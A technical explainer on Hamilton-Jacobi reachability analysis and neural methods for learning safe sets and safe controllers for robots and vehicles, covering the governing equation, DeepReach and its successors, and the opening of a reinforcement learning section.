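# Training Safe Neural Controllers with Reachability Analysis: Self-Supervised and Reinforcement Learning

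## What does a reachability-based safe set demand of a controller?

Reachability analysis is the part of control theory that studies where a moving system can end up. Given a model of how an aircraft, car or robot moves and a definition of failure, it computes every state from which some controller can still prevent failure, and the control actions that do so. Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability, named after the partial differential equation it is based on, is a particularly general version that handles nonlinear motion, bounded disturbances such as wind, and sets of any shape. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) lists aircraft auto-landing, aerial refuelling and path planning for large groups of vehicles among its applications.

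The exact computation becomes impractical when it takes more than about six numbers to describe a system's state, as it does for most robots. Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate the answer. One family of methods trains a network on the governing equation or on sets computed from a known model. Another uses reinforcement learning, in which the network improves through simulated trial and error. Both approximate the same quantity, the safety value.

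### The safety value

The state x of a system is the list of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines its future motion. For a car on a straight road, position and speed are enough. The control u is what the controller chooses, within limits, such as braking force, steering rate, or rotor thrust. The disturbance d, which also has limits, covers everything the controller does not choose, such as wind, another vehicle, or modeling error. The dynamics f give the rate at which the state changes, dx/dt = f(x, u, d).

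Reachability analysis represents failure as a set of states. The safety margin l(x) is a function that is positive outside this set and zero or negative inside it. It is usually a signed distance, so l(x) = 3 means the system is three metres from the nearest obstacle.

The safety value V is the smallest margin the system will meet from now until the end of the horizon T, if the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst:

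V(x, t) = max over u, min over d, of [ the minimum of l(x(τ)) for τ from t to T ]

The inner minimum gives the value at the worst moment of one trajectory. The outer two operations form a game in which the controller maximizes that value and the disturbance minimizes it. The disturbance has a small advantage because at each instant it can depend on the control just chosen, though not on future controls. Real disturbances such as wind don't react to a pilot, but Bansal and colleagues explain that one of the possible disturbances will happen to be the worst for the chosen control, and a guarantee has to cover it.

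The controller can guarantee that the system avoids failure for the whole horizon if V is positive, but not if V is zero or negative. In *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) found that standard theorems omit two conditions needed for this interpretation: the failure set must include its own boundary, and the velocities that the disturbance can produce must form a convex set, one without gaps. In their counterexample, a vehicle drifts toward a single forbidden point while the disturbance pushes it left or right, always at full strength. The value at a start directly in line with the point is zero, which should mean unsafe. Yet the controller can always avoid the point, because the disturbance must push to one side at some moment and the controller can then push the same way. The problem occurs only on the boundary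 V = 0, and the researchers do not think practitioners need to worry about it.

### A car and a wall

Take a car at distance d from a wall, closing at speed v, with maximum braking a. (There is no disturbance yet, so the letter d is free.) Failure means touching the wall, so the margin is simply l = d. Under full braking the car stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers v²/(2a) on the way, and no gentler use of the brakes covers less. The smallest margin it will ever see is what remains:

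V = d − v²/(2a)

With a = 5 m/s² and v = 10 m/s, the car needs 10 m to stop. From 15 m away the value is 5, so the car can stop with 5 m to spare. From 8 m away the value is −2. The car's current margin is still 8 m, but it can no longer avoid the wall. It will hit at about 4.5 m/s under full braking, and faster under gentler braking.

A state outside the failure set can therefore still be unsafe. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the basic problem of safety-critical control is that an action that breaks no constraint now can still lead to a state where failure is unavoidable. A controller that responded only to l would let the car cross the 10 m line at full speed. The line's distance grows with the square of the speed, so at 20 m/s it lies at 40 m.

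If air drag also slows the car, by b·v², the stopping distance becomes (1/2b)·ln(1 + b·v²/a). *Data-Driven Reachable Set Computation using Adaptive Gaussian Process Classification* (2019) derives this formula in an appendix. With b = 0.01 per metre, the car needs 9.1 m instead of 10, and as b goes to zero the expression returns to v²/(2a). A disturbance can lengthen the stopping distance. If a wet road can take away up to 1 m/s² of braking, the controller must plan for the worst case of 4 m/s² throughout, which requires 12.5 m without drag. A car that starts 11 m away may well stop in time, since the road may turn out dry, but this is not guaranteed.

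The value also depends on the horizon. Over a horizon of one second, full braking from 10 m/s covers 7.5 m, so the car at 8 m has a value of +0.5 and counts as safe, even though it hits the wall a tenth of a second later. Once the horizon is longer than the two seconds the car needs to stop, V depends only on the state. Many learning methods try to learn this long-run value directly, where it exists.

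A reachability-based safe set constrains a controller only at the set's boundary. Far from the boundary, the driver may coast or brake gently. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) gives the general rule that a system starting in the safe set may apply any control, provided it applies the optimal safe control when it reaches the boundary. Safety filters, the runtime rules that override a task controller at the boundary, rely on this freedom. The hard part is knowing where the boundary is and which control to apply there.

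### Four kinds of set

The sign of V divides the states into two sets, and two related sets are also common. The last column is for a car moving at 10 m/s that can brake or coast but not accelerate. The horizon is long enough for the car to stop, unless the entry gives a different horizon.

| Set | Which states belong to it | The car at 10 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe set | Some control avoids failure against every disturbance | More than 10 m from the wall |
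| Backward reachable tube (BRT) | The worst disturbance forces failure within the horizon, whatever the control | 10 m or less |
| Reach-avoid set | Some control reaches a goal with no failure on the way | More than 10 m and at most 32 m, if the goal is to stand within 2 m of the wall in 4 seconds |
| Forward reachable set | Every state that one given controller leads to from given starts | Under full braking from 15 m: distances from 15 m down to 5 m, as the speed falls to zero |

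A backward reachable tube covers failure at any time within the horizon, whereas a backward reachable set, in strict usage, covers only failure at exactly the final time, which is rarely what a safety engineer wants.

A forward set that avoids failure proves that one particular controller is safe from the starting states analyzed. If the set touches failure, that controller may be at fault, and another might have avoided failure. The backward tube determines whether any controller could avoid failure from those states.

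Papers use reachability terms inconsistently. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, use "backward reachable tube" for the states that can reach a desirable target, so being in the tube is desirable. Definitions of reach-avoid also differ. Bansal and Tomlin require the system to avoid failure for the whole horizon, even after it reaches the goal, while Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, require this only until it arrives. A drone that lands on its pad and then rolls off the roof would fail under Bansal and Tomlin's definition but succeed under the other.

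### The Hamilton-Jacobi equation

The car is simple enough to solve by hand. For most systems the value has to come from an equation, and the equation follows from one observation about minimums. Let a short time δ pass. The smallest margin over the whole future is either the margin right now or the smallest margin from the next state onward:

V(x, t) = min{ l(x), max over u, min over d, of V(x + f·δ, t + δ) }

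For small δ the second term is close to V + δ·(V_t + H). Here V_t is the rate at which V changes with time at a fixed state, and H, the Hamiltonian, is the rate at which V changes because the state moves:

H = max over u, min over d, of ∇V · f(x, u, d)

The gradient ∇V lists how steeply V rises along each coordinate of the state. Subtracting V from both sides and letting δ shrink gives the HJ variational inequality, in the form that Bansal and Tomlin use:

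min{ V_t + H, l − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x)

The minimum of two terms is zero only if neither is negative and at least one is zero, so at every state l − V = 0 or V_t + H = 0. Where l − V = 0, the present margin is the smallest the system will meet, as with a car already backing away from the wall. Where V_t + H = 0, the smallest margin still lies ahead, and if both sides play optimally, the value stays constant as the system moves toward it. The l − V term also keeps V from exceeding the present margin. Without it, a trajectory that passed through an obstacle and came out the other side could be counted as safe.

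The terminal condition V(x, T) = l(x) sets the value at the final time to the present margin, since no future remains. The computation starts there and runs backward in time. The condition is necessary because a constant function, set low enough, also satisfies the inequality but is useless.

The car's formula passes the test. Its distance shrinks at rate v, and its speed falls at rate u, where u lies between 0 and a. V rises by 1 for each extra metre of distance and falls by v/a for each extra metre per second, so

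∇V · f = −v + (v/a)·u

The best choice is u = a, which makes this zero. The long-run value does not change with time, so V_t is also zero. The other term, l − V, is v²/(2a), which is never negative, so the minimum is zero, as required.

The same line also gives a safe control, which is the u that maximizes ∇V · f. Here the coefficient of u is v/a, which is positive for any approaching car, so the safe control is full braking. At 10 m/s, coasting would reduce V at 10 m per second, and half braking would reduce it at 5 m per second. A controller that has V and its gradient needs no further planning, but an error in the gradient can lead to the wrong control even where V is nearly right.

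The best control sits at its limit in most mechanical systems, not only in this example, because their dynamics are affine in the control, meaning that u is only multiplied and added: f = f₀(x) + f₁(x)·u. Then ∇V · f is a straight-line function of each component of u, so it reaches its maximum at one end of that component's range. The component goes to its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and to its lower limit if the coefficient is negative, and its value makes no difference if the coefficient is zero. Control engineers call this "bang-bang" control. With several independent controls, the optimum lies at a corner of a box. Chilakamarri, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Reachability Analysis for Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, use this to find the best control with little knowledge of the dynamics, by trying the corners in a simulator and keeping the best. A system with n controls has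 2^n corners, but n + 1 trials are enough because each component can be settled separately. The same rule applies to the disturbance, with the signs reversed. These results are exact in continuous time, but only approximate for a controller that acts in discrete steps, and the approximation is good when the steps are short.

One mathematical difficulty remains. Minimums and maximums put creases in a function, and at a crease the gradient does not exist. A car heading straight for a post gives an example. Dead ahead, swerving left and swerving right are equally good, and V has a sharp-bottomed valley there, because a small shift to either side makes one of the two swerves easier. Mathematicians deal with this through "viscosity solutions", which replace the missing gradient at a crease with conditions on smooth functions that touch V there from above or below. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues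 (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, prove under mild assumptions that the value function is the only viscosity solution of its equation with the right terminal condition. They also set out the equations for the other standard tasks side by side. For reach-avoid, with a second function r(x) that is positive inside the goal, the equation becomes

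min{ l − V, max{ r − V, V_t + H } } = 0, with V(x, T) = min{ l(x), r(x) }

The new inner maximum lets the system cash in its position at the goal whenever that beats carrying on.

### Why grids stop at about six dimensions

The classical way to solve the equation is to lay a grid over the state space, store V at every grid point, and step backward from the terminal condition. The method is accurate, and its errors shrink as the grid gets finer, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. This is the "curse of dimensionality". With 51 points along each axis, a grid for three state variables has about 133,000 points, one for four has 6.8 million, and one for six has 17.6 billion, which takes some 70 gigabytes to store a single copy of V in single precision. A drone described by its position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate has twelve state variables,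 so its grid would have about 3 × 10²⁰ points. Refining the grid also adds work quickly. Halving the spacing in four dimensions gives sixteen times as many points and about thirty-two times the work, because the permitted time step shrinks with the spacing.

Accounts of the practical limit differ slightly. Bansal and Tomlin put it at five dimensions, and mention attempts at seven on very coarse grids, where numerical errors soon accumulated. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) gives six as the most anyone has deployed. Faster hardware has not removed the limit. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a solver for graphics processors that finishes a four-dimensional pursuit problem in 16 milliseconds with 31 points per axis, fast enough to recompute the tube while the robot moves.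 At 51 points per axis, a four-dimensional solve takes 0.22 seconds, nearly seven times what a 30-per-second control loop allows. Weekly and Bayen describe four dimensions as the ceiling for real-time use, and note that their work changes only the constants, not the exponential growth.

Some systems can be solved without a grid over the full state space. If the dynamics split into weakly connected parts, an engineer can solve the parts separately, and for linear dynamics there are formulas that give V at a single state without any grid. A neural network doesn't require either kind of structure. It stores V in its weights, and the number of weights it needs depends on how complicated V is, not directly on the number of state dimensions. However, nobody knows in advance how large the network's errors will be or where they will occur.

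### Sums and minimums

Reinforcement learning (RL) brings its own vocabulary. At each step the learner observes a state s, takes an action, and receives a next state and a number, the reward r. A policy is a rule for choosing actions from states, which is what a control engineer means by a controller. The value function of a policy gives the total reward to expect from each state under that policy, with later rewards counting for less:

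V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away is weighted at a little over a third of an immediate one. Many current methods train two networks together, a critic that estimates the value and an actor that represents the policy. The critic learns from the outcomes of the actor's actions, and training shifts the actor toward actions with higher critic estimates.

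The safety value fits into this scheme, with V as the critic and the safe control as the actor. But the standard objective is a sum, while the safety value is a minimum, and El-Hajj and colleagues identify this mismatch as the main obstacle to joining the two fields. For example, consider two short drone flights past a building, and suppose the designer penalizes the drone at each step for every metre by which its margin falls short of 3 m.

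| Flight | Margin at each of five steps (m) | Sum of penalties | Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | Minimum margin (m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: follows the wall closely | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 5 | 4.10 | 2 |
| B: stays well clear, then clips a corner | 5, 5, −1, 5, 5 | 4 | 3.24 | −1 |

The sum favours flight B, which crashes. The minimum favours flight A, which never does.

A better-chosen penalty helps. Adding 100 for each step in the failure set raises B's total penalty to 104, compared with 5 for A, but discounting weakens this fix. At γ = 0.9, the same collision fifty steps from now adds only about 0.54, while following the wall at a safe two metres forever adds up to 10. A larger failure penalty or a γ closer to 1 moves the problem further into the future, but the designer must still check that it is far enough away. Penalizing only failure does separate safe flights from unsafe ones,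 since only a flight that never fails has a total of zero. But it gives no credit for a near miss over a direct hit, and once the designer adds a reward for speed or progress, enough of that reward can outweigh a crash.

The minimum has no trade-off weight to tune. The worst moment determines the score, whenever it comes and however good the rest was. The minimum ignores duration, so a flight that dips to 2 m once scores the same as one that spends an hour at 2 m, which is usually acceptable for safety.

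The older HJ equation for accumulated cost, which Bansal and colleagues give for comparison, has the running cost inside H and no l − V term. In the reachability equation, the l − V term makes the value depend on the worst moment of a trajectory rather than on an accumulated total. RL relies on updates that pull every starting guess toward one answer. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a discounted sum gives such an update but the long-run minimum does not, which is why RL methods for safety bring a discount factor back in.

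## How can a network learn the safe set from the governing equation alone?

The HJ equation is a local condition that the true safety value V satisfies at every state and time. We can compute the residual, the amount by which a guess for V violates the equation, without knowing the true V. We can therefore train a neural network by adjusting its weights until the residual is small at many sampled states. DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2020, works this way, and most later methods in this line modify it. Networks trained on a physical equation are called physics-informed neural networks, or PINNs.

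### Training on the residual

The car is again 15 m from the wall at 10 m/s, with braking of 5 m/s² and a true value of 5 m. A half-trained network might output V = d − v²/(4a), an optimistic guess that halves the stopping distance and gives 10 m. Under full braking, this guess changes at a rate of −v + v/2, or −5 m per second, whereas the true value would stay constant. The other term, l − V, is 5, so the residual is min{−5, 5} = −5. A pessimistic guess that doubles the stopping distance, V = d − v²/a, gives a residual of +10. DeepReach's loss uses only the size of the residual, so it does not distinguish optimistic errors from pessimistic ones, although only the optimistic ones are dangerous. *ConDR* (2026) tries to remove this weakness.

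The DeepReach network takes a state x and a time t and returns one number, V(x, t). It has three layers of 512 units and fewer than a million weights, compared with billions of entries for a six-dimensional grid. Deep-learning software can differentiate a network's output with respect to its inputs, which gives V_t and ∇V at any sampled point. The Hamiltonian H then follows from ∇V and the dynamics.

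Bansal and Tomlin's main test case shows how. Two vehicles move at the same constant speed v and can only steer, and the pursuer tries to get within 0.25 m of the evader. Three numbers describe the game: the relative position (x₁, x₂) and the relative heading x₃. The evader's turning rate is the control and the pursuer's is the disturbance, and both lie between −ω and ω. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the components of ∇V, both players do best at one of their limits, and

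H = p₁(−v + v·cos x₃) + p₂·v·sin x₃ + ω·|p₁x₂ − p₂x₁ − p₃| − ω·|p₃|

The first absolute value is what the evader can gain by steering, and the second is what the pursuer can take away. Evaluating H requires no search over controls.

The loss that training reduces has two parts:

loss = |V(x, T) − l(x)| + λ·|min{ V_t + H, l − V }|

The first part of the loss applies only to samples at the final time T and ties the network to the terminal condition. The second part is the residual, and the weight λ balances the two. Bansal and Tomlin chose λ to make both parts about equal at the start.

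In each training step, the program draws 65,000 states uniformly at random from the region of interest. For the first 10,000 steps, it sets λ to zero and samples only the final time, T, until the network reproduces l(x). Over the next 100,000 steps, it samples times from a window that starts at T and slowly widens backward to the beginning of the horizon. The curriculum runs backward because the value at each time depends on the values at later times. A network that trains on the whole horizon at once spends its early steps making its values consistent with later values that are still wrong.

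The trained network also provides the controller. At each moment, the program computes ∇V at the current state and applies the safe control that follows from it.

### Sine activations

Between its layers, a network applies a simple nonlinear function called an activation. The most common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU network's output is therefore made up of flat pieces. With enough pieces it can come close to V, but its gradient is constant on each piece and jumps where pieces meet. This matters in DeepReach, though not in most applications, because the gradient enters the loss through V_t and H, and the controller later depends on it.

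Bansal and Tomlin used sine activations instead. The derivative of a sine is a cosine, which is the same wave shifted, so the gradient of a sine network can be as detailed as its output. They trained networks on the pursuit game with sine, ReLU, tanh and sigmoid activations, using five random starts for each. Only the sine networks found the correct solution, and the others had mean squared errors about ten times as large. Tanh and sigmoid are smooth, so jumps in the gradient cannot be the whole explanation. Bansal and Tomlin cite earlier evidence that smooth, non-periodic networks represent derivatives poorly even when trained on plenty of correct data.

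Sine activations now look helpful but not essential. In *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Park and Tu (2026) trained a network on the same pursuit game using swish, a smooth relative of ReLU, and no curriculum, although they did build the terminal condition into the network, a later improvement. Even with uniform sampling, the states that the network labelled safe overlapped by 97% with the states that its controller kept safe in simulation.

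### From three dimensions to ten

| Problem | State variables | Training time | Evidence of accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pursuit game in relative coordinates | 3 | 16 hours | Mean squared error of 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ against the analytical solution |
| The same game, with separate coordinates for each vehicle | 6 | 17 hours | Mean squared error of 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ against the same solution |
| Two evaders and one pursuer | 9 | 20 hours | Simulated trajectories |
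| Two cars passing a stranded vehicle | 10 | 25 hours | Simulated trajectories |

In the three-dimensional game, the error corresponds to about 0.014 m, compared with a capture radius of 0.25 m. The BRT volume error, the share of states on the wrong side of the boundary, was 0.43%. Training took sixteen hours, far longer than a grid solver needs for three dimensions, but the training time barely grew when the number of dimensions doubled.

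The six-dimensional result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the value still depends only on where the vehicles are relative to each other. The network therefore had to learn the same three-dimensional function from redundant inputs. Bansal and Tomlin don't expect DeepReach to escape the curse of dimensionality in general, but they suggest that the value functions of many common robots have a simple underlying structure that networks, unlike grids, can exploit.

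Earlier methods could not solve the nine-dimensional game, so engineers usually approximated it by computing the unsafe set for each pair of vehicles and taking the union. This misses states where a manoeuvre that saves one evader from the pursuer puts it in the path of the other evader. DeepReach found a region of such states. When the pursuer started inside this region, it forced the two evaders to collide with each other, and when it started just outside, both escaped narrowly. No exact solution exists for comparison, so these examples support the learned boundary but don't measure its error.

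The ten-dimensional problem is a reach-avoid task. A car has to move into the oncoming lane to get around a stranded vehicle while another car approaches, and both must reach their destinations without leaving the road. They collide if they follow their planned paths. When DeepReach's controller takes over at the boundary of the reach-avoid set, the first car passes closer to the stranded vehicle and the second swerves toward the kerb. Without retraining, the same network also handled a case in which the first car did not adjust and the second started closer to the centre line.

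### Building in the terminal condition

DeepReach's loss treats the terminal condition as one of two goals, so the network satisfies it only approximately. The approximation keeps shifting during training, while the curriculum builds all earlier values on top of it. Singh, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes*, removed the problem by changing what the network represents:

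V(x, t) = l(x) + (T − t)·O(x, t)

Here O is the network's output. At t = T the second term is zero whatever the weights are, so the terminal condition always holds exactly, and the loss no longer needs its first part or λ. O is the change from the present margin to the eventual minimum, divided by the time remaining. For the car at 10 m/s with four seconds to go, V is 10 m below l, so O should be −2.5.

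At the final time t = T, the time derivative V_t equals −O, so a network with random initial weights starts with random slopes in time. Singh and colleagues first train O toward zero at t = T, which mainly reduces the variation between random initializations.

The comparison between methods uses recovered volume, which is the share of the state space still classed as safe after a statistical test. The test raises the threshold for calling a state safe until only about one in 10,000 of the states still classed as safe is expected to fail. For the wheel and the rocket, which have to reach a goal, recovered volume is the share of states from which they can do so.

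| System | State variables | DeepReach | V = l + O | V = l + (T − t)·O |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rimless wheel, a simple model of walking | 2 | 44.1% | 41.1% | 51.4% |
| Bicycle robot among five obstacles | 5 | 41.4% | 35.4% | 61.1% |
| Rocket landing on a pad | 6 | 0.4% | 11.7% | 33.4% |
| Three aircraft avoiding collision | 9 | 62.3% | 55.1% | 68.6% |

In the V = l + O variant, the network also learns only a correction to l, but nothing forces the correction to be zero at the final time. This variant did worse than DeepReach on three of the four systems, so the improvement comes from satisfying the final-time condition exactly. Singh and colleagues trained DeepReach with a scheme that rebalances the two parts of the loss during training, so a badly chosen λ does not explain its results either.

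For the bicycle robot, the unsafe sets from DeepReach and the exact version looked similar before the statistical correction, with 92% and 95% of the true volume respectively. But DeepReach made larger errors in places such as the narrow gaps between obstacles. Because the correction applies the same safety allowance everywhere, large errors in a few places can make it too cautious elsewhere.

Training is still purely self-supervised with this fix, because the function l is part of the problem statement and no values of V are supplied for any earlier time.

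### Labels from linearized dynamics

Training on the residual alone still often led to poor solutions in higher dimensions and on more difficult systems. *Linear Supervision for Nonlinear, High-Dimensional Neural Control and Differential Games* (Sharpless, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives the network a rough solution to refine. The method replaces the system's dynamics with a linear approximation, for which the Hopf formula gives the value at any single state and time without a grid. The network trains on these linear values together with the residual of the true, nonlinear equation. Sharpless and colleagues report gains in speed or accuracy on a 50-dimensional game and a 10-dimensional quadrotor.

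Training stops being purely self-supervised here, because the network now trains on target values for V, and those targets are for a slightly different system. For instance, a model of a car linearized around a heading of zero assumes that the car moves forward at its full speed v and sideways at v times the heading angle in radians. At 90 degrees, the model still has the car moving forward at v, and sideways at 1.57v, while a real car moves only sideways, at v. Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues (2025), in *MADR*, note that the method has trouble with such angles, which appear in most robots.

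### Labels from simulated control

*Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (Feng, Qiu and Bansal, 2025) showed that DeepReach can fail on very simple systems even with the exact terminal condition. One was a drone that moves only up and down between a floor and a ceiling. Its state is its height and vertical speed, and a third input to the network sets the strength of its thrust. DeepReach's mean squared error was 7.81, it labelled far too many states safe, and the statistical test could not certify any of them. On the F1Tenth, a small racing car with seven state variables, the network stayed at V = l throughout the curriculum.

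The equation shows why training can easily get stuck at V = l. If V equals l at all times, then V_t and l − V are both zero, and the residual is min{H, 0}. For the racing car, l is the distance to the edge of the track, so H is the rate at which that distance is changing. When the car is moving away from the nearest edge, H is positive and the residual is zero. A network that has learned only the terminal condition therefore has zero residual in roughly half of all states. In the remaining states, the residual shows that neighbouring values are inconsistent, but not what they should be.

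Feng and colleagues supplied approximate values with model predictive control (MPC), a family of methods that choose controls by simulating possible futures. For a given starting state, their program generates 100 random control sequences, simulates each in steps of 0.02 seconds, and records the smallest margin along the way. It keeps the sequence with the largest minimum margin, samples 100 new variations around it, and repeats this for ten rounds. The largest minimum margin found becomes the state's label. Apart from time-step errors, a label can be too low but not too high, because no sampled sequence can do better than the best possible control. Every later state on the best trajectory also receives a label, so 300 starting states yielded about 10,000 labels in roughly a second.

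Training has three phases. The network first fits the labels. In the second phase, it follows the backward curriculum, and its loss includes both the labels and the residual. Random search becomes unreliable over long horizons, so each time the curriculum moves back 0.2 seconds, the program generates new labels by simulating only the next 0.2 seconds and using the network's own value for the rest. In the last phase, a label that exposes a false positive has a weight of 100.

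| System | State variables | Residual only | Labels only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vertical drone | 2, plus thrust strength | 0% | 0% | 24.6% |
| F1Tenth racing car | 7 | 0% | 0% | 76.1% |
| Quadrotor avoiding a pillar | 13 | 71.3% | 43.0% | 93.7% |
| Publisher-subscriber system | 40 | 38.2% | not tested | 97.1% |

The table gives recovered volumes at a 99.9% safety level. For the drone, the true safe volume is 26.2%, so the combined method recovered nearly all of it, and its mean squared error fell to 0.009. The last row gives the percentage of the true reachable tube recovered for an artificial system in which one variable influences 39 others that do not affect each other. This problem splits into small parts, so it has an exact solution and is much easier than its 40 dimensions suggest.

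Training on labels alone failed despite much larger datasets, with about 10 million labels for the drone and 15 million for the quadrotor. The drone's labels were noisy and the quadrotor's were too sparse. The residual fills the gaps between labels. It also helps the learned controller outperform MPC, the source of the labels. At speeds above 6 m/s, the learned controller kept the racing car safe from 76.9% of starting states, compared with 69.4% for MPC alone.

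The backward curriculum mattered more than either of the other phases. Without it, the recovered volume fell to zero for both the quadrotor and the racing car. Omitting either the initial fit to the labels or the last phase made almost no difference for the quadrotor and lowered the racing car's recovered volume by about ten percentage points. The number of labels also matters on hard problems. The racing car's recovered volume was zero with 150,000 starting states and 76% with 300,000.

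Later papers call this method MPC-guided DeepReach. It is semi-supervised, but its labels come from the same known dynamics as the equation and need no human or outside solver. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026) extends the labels from avoiding failure to reach-avoid problems and applies the method to spacecraft docking.

### Adding an adversary

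The MPC labels assume that nothing opposes the controller. With a disturbance or an opponent, each label would require a search over both players' actions, with a worst-case response for every candidate control. In MADR (MPC-guided Adversarial DeepReach), Teoh and colleagues avoid this double search by using the network's current value function to choose one player's actions. For the first dataset, the program searches over controls while the disturbance follows the gradient of the value function. For the second, it searches over disturbances while the controller follows the gradient. The same network trains on both datasets.

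The labels now depend on the network's quality. A poor network produces weak disturbances, so the first dataset will contain values that are too high. Teoh and colleagues therefore skip the initial fit to labels and collect the first datasets only after the curriculum has run for a while on the residual. The search over disturbances also helps, because it can find harmful disturbances that the network's gradient misses.

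MADR was tested on a six-dimensional pursuit game that could also be solved on a grid. The true unsafe set filled 7.51% of the region examined. MADR's filled 7.82%, which is slightly cautious, and plain DeepReach's filled only 4.60%. The reported overlaps with the grid solution, 0.997 for MADR and 0.969 for DeepReach, understate the difference between the two methods because they appear to measure the safe set, which takes up over 92% of the region. Given the volumes above, DeepReach's overlap with the true unsafe set can be at most 61%.

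Teoh and colleagues tested evaders against the pursuer from the grid solution in 100 games that started just inside the true safe set, where an evader has almost no room for error. The pursuer caught the grid solution's evader in 10% of the games, MADR's in 17%, and DeepReach's in 71%. The grid evader's losses show that even a numerically exact value function gives imperfect control when the steps are discrete and the margin is small. In a game between two drones with 20 state variables, MADR's pursuer caught 4% of MADR evaders, 10% of DeepReach evaders, and 21% of evaders that used MPC alone.

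In long pursuits between equally matched players, the evader is safe from most states, and the pursuer's value function gives little guidance on how to get closer. Teoh and colleagues trained a second value function that rewards the pursuer for keeping the largest future distance between the players small, and switched to it when there was no prospect of capture. On wheeled TurtleBot robots, the pursuer from the grid solution took an average of 31 seconds to catch the grid solution's evader. MADR's pursuer took 84 seconds without the second function and 37 with it, and DeepReach's took 355. Each average covers only six starting positions.

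### Choosing better samples instead

Methods that use labels add information about V, but they also change where the network trains, because the labels lie along simulated trajectories. Park and Tu asked whether changing the training states would be enough by itself. Their method, Steer2Reach (S2R), simulates 512 trajectories from random states for 50 steps. At each step, both the control and the disturbance follow the gradient of the current network, with a little random noise added for exploration. S2R then computes the residual at the states these trajectories visit. It ignores the margins along the trajectories, so it produces no labels.

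S2R is therefore purely self-supervised, and it uses neither the curriculum nor sine activations. Park and Tu tighten the built-in terminal condition by writing V = l − (T − t)·ρ, where ρ cannot be negative, so V never exceeds the present margin l. In their tests, this helped somewhat, but much less than the change in sampling.

| System | Uniform samples, residual only | MPC-guided DeepReach | S2R |
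| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vertical drone | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Pursuit game, 3 dimensions | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| F1Tenth racing car | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Quadrotor | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Publisher-subscriber system | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The scores measure the overlap between the states a network labels safe and the states from which its own controller stays safe in simulation. A weak controller can score well if the network's labels match what the controller achieves. The three systems with known solutions allow a stricter comparison. On these, S2R had lower errors in V than MPC-guided DeepReach, by a factor of 1.3 on the pursuit game, 2 on the drone and almost 6 on the 40-dimensional system.

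Park and Tu also tried a standard alternative that takes more samples where the residual is largest. It scored 0.42 on the racing car, worse than uniform sampling, and zero on the 40-dimensional system. A large residual shows where the network is inconsistent, but the error that caused it may lie further along the trajectory.

The racing car remains the clear exception to S2R's success. Its equations of motion contain terms that divide by speed and by speed squared, so small numerical errors grow quickly and the simulated trajectories leave the region of interest. Park and Tu tried pushing stray states back to the edge of the region, which crowded the samples there, and discarding them, which crowded the samples near the start of each trajectory. MPC-guided DeepReach is less affected by bad trajectories because it uses them mainly to produce approximate labels. On present evidence, the equation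 alone can be enough even in 40 dimensions when the problem has a simple structure and can be simulated accurately, but for stiff systems like the racing car, the successful method still uses labels.

### What training on the equation requires

All these methods need the velocity f(x, u, d) at any state the program samples, including states that a real robot could reach only by crashing. They do not need derivatives of f, except for the linear approximation that Sharpless and colleagues use. A simulator can therefore replace written equations, as Chilakamarri and colleagues showed, if the program can set the simulator to any state. The designer must also supply l and the limits on the control and the disturbance.

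The program must compute H millions of times, which is practical only if it can find the best control and worst disturbance quickly. When both enter the dynamics linearly, they lie at the limits of their allowed ranges. Gelphman, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Training of High-Dimensional Optimal Control*, point out that many practical problems, including the re-entry of a space shuttle, have no explicit formula for H. Each evaluation then requires solving an optimization problem, and training has to differentiate through its solution.

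Accurate gradients are the most demanding requirement. The residual contains ∇V, and each training step has to compute how ∇V changes with the weights, which means differentiating the network twice. According to Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, this makes training sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. Their own method measures the change in V by evaluating the network at a nearby state instead of differentiating it. It divides the horizon into short slices and solves them one at a time, backward from T, with

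V(x, t) = min{ l(x), (1 − β)·V(x, t + Δt) + β·max over u of V(x + f·Δs, t) }

Here Δt is the length of a slice, Δs is the length of a short simulated step, and β = Δt/(Δt + Δs). The first V inside the minimum comes from the slice already solved, and the second comes from the current slice. The program trains the network by ordinary regression on the right-hand side, combined with simulated trajectories, and needs ∇V only to choose controls. Lee and colleagues found the method competitive with the residual-based methods on the vertical drone, the 13-dimensional quadrotor and the 40-dimensional system. On the two systems where they could check the boundary of the safe set, the method was more accurate and depended less on the learning rate.

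## How does reinforcement learning learn a safe set from simulated experience?

Unlike training on the HJ equation, reinforcement learning needs only transitions, each consisting of a state s, its margin l(s), the learner's action a, and the next state s′. A simulator can supply millions of them. The learner must work out long-run safety from these single steps, using estimates of later states' safety that are still inaccurate.

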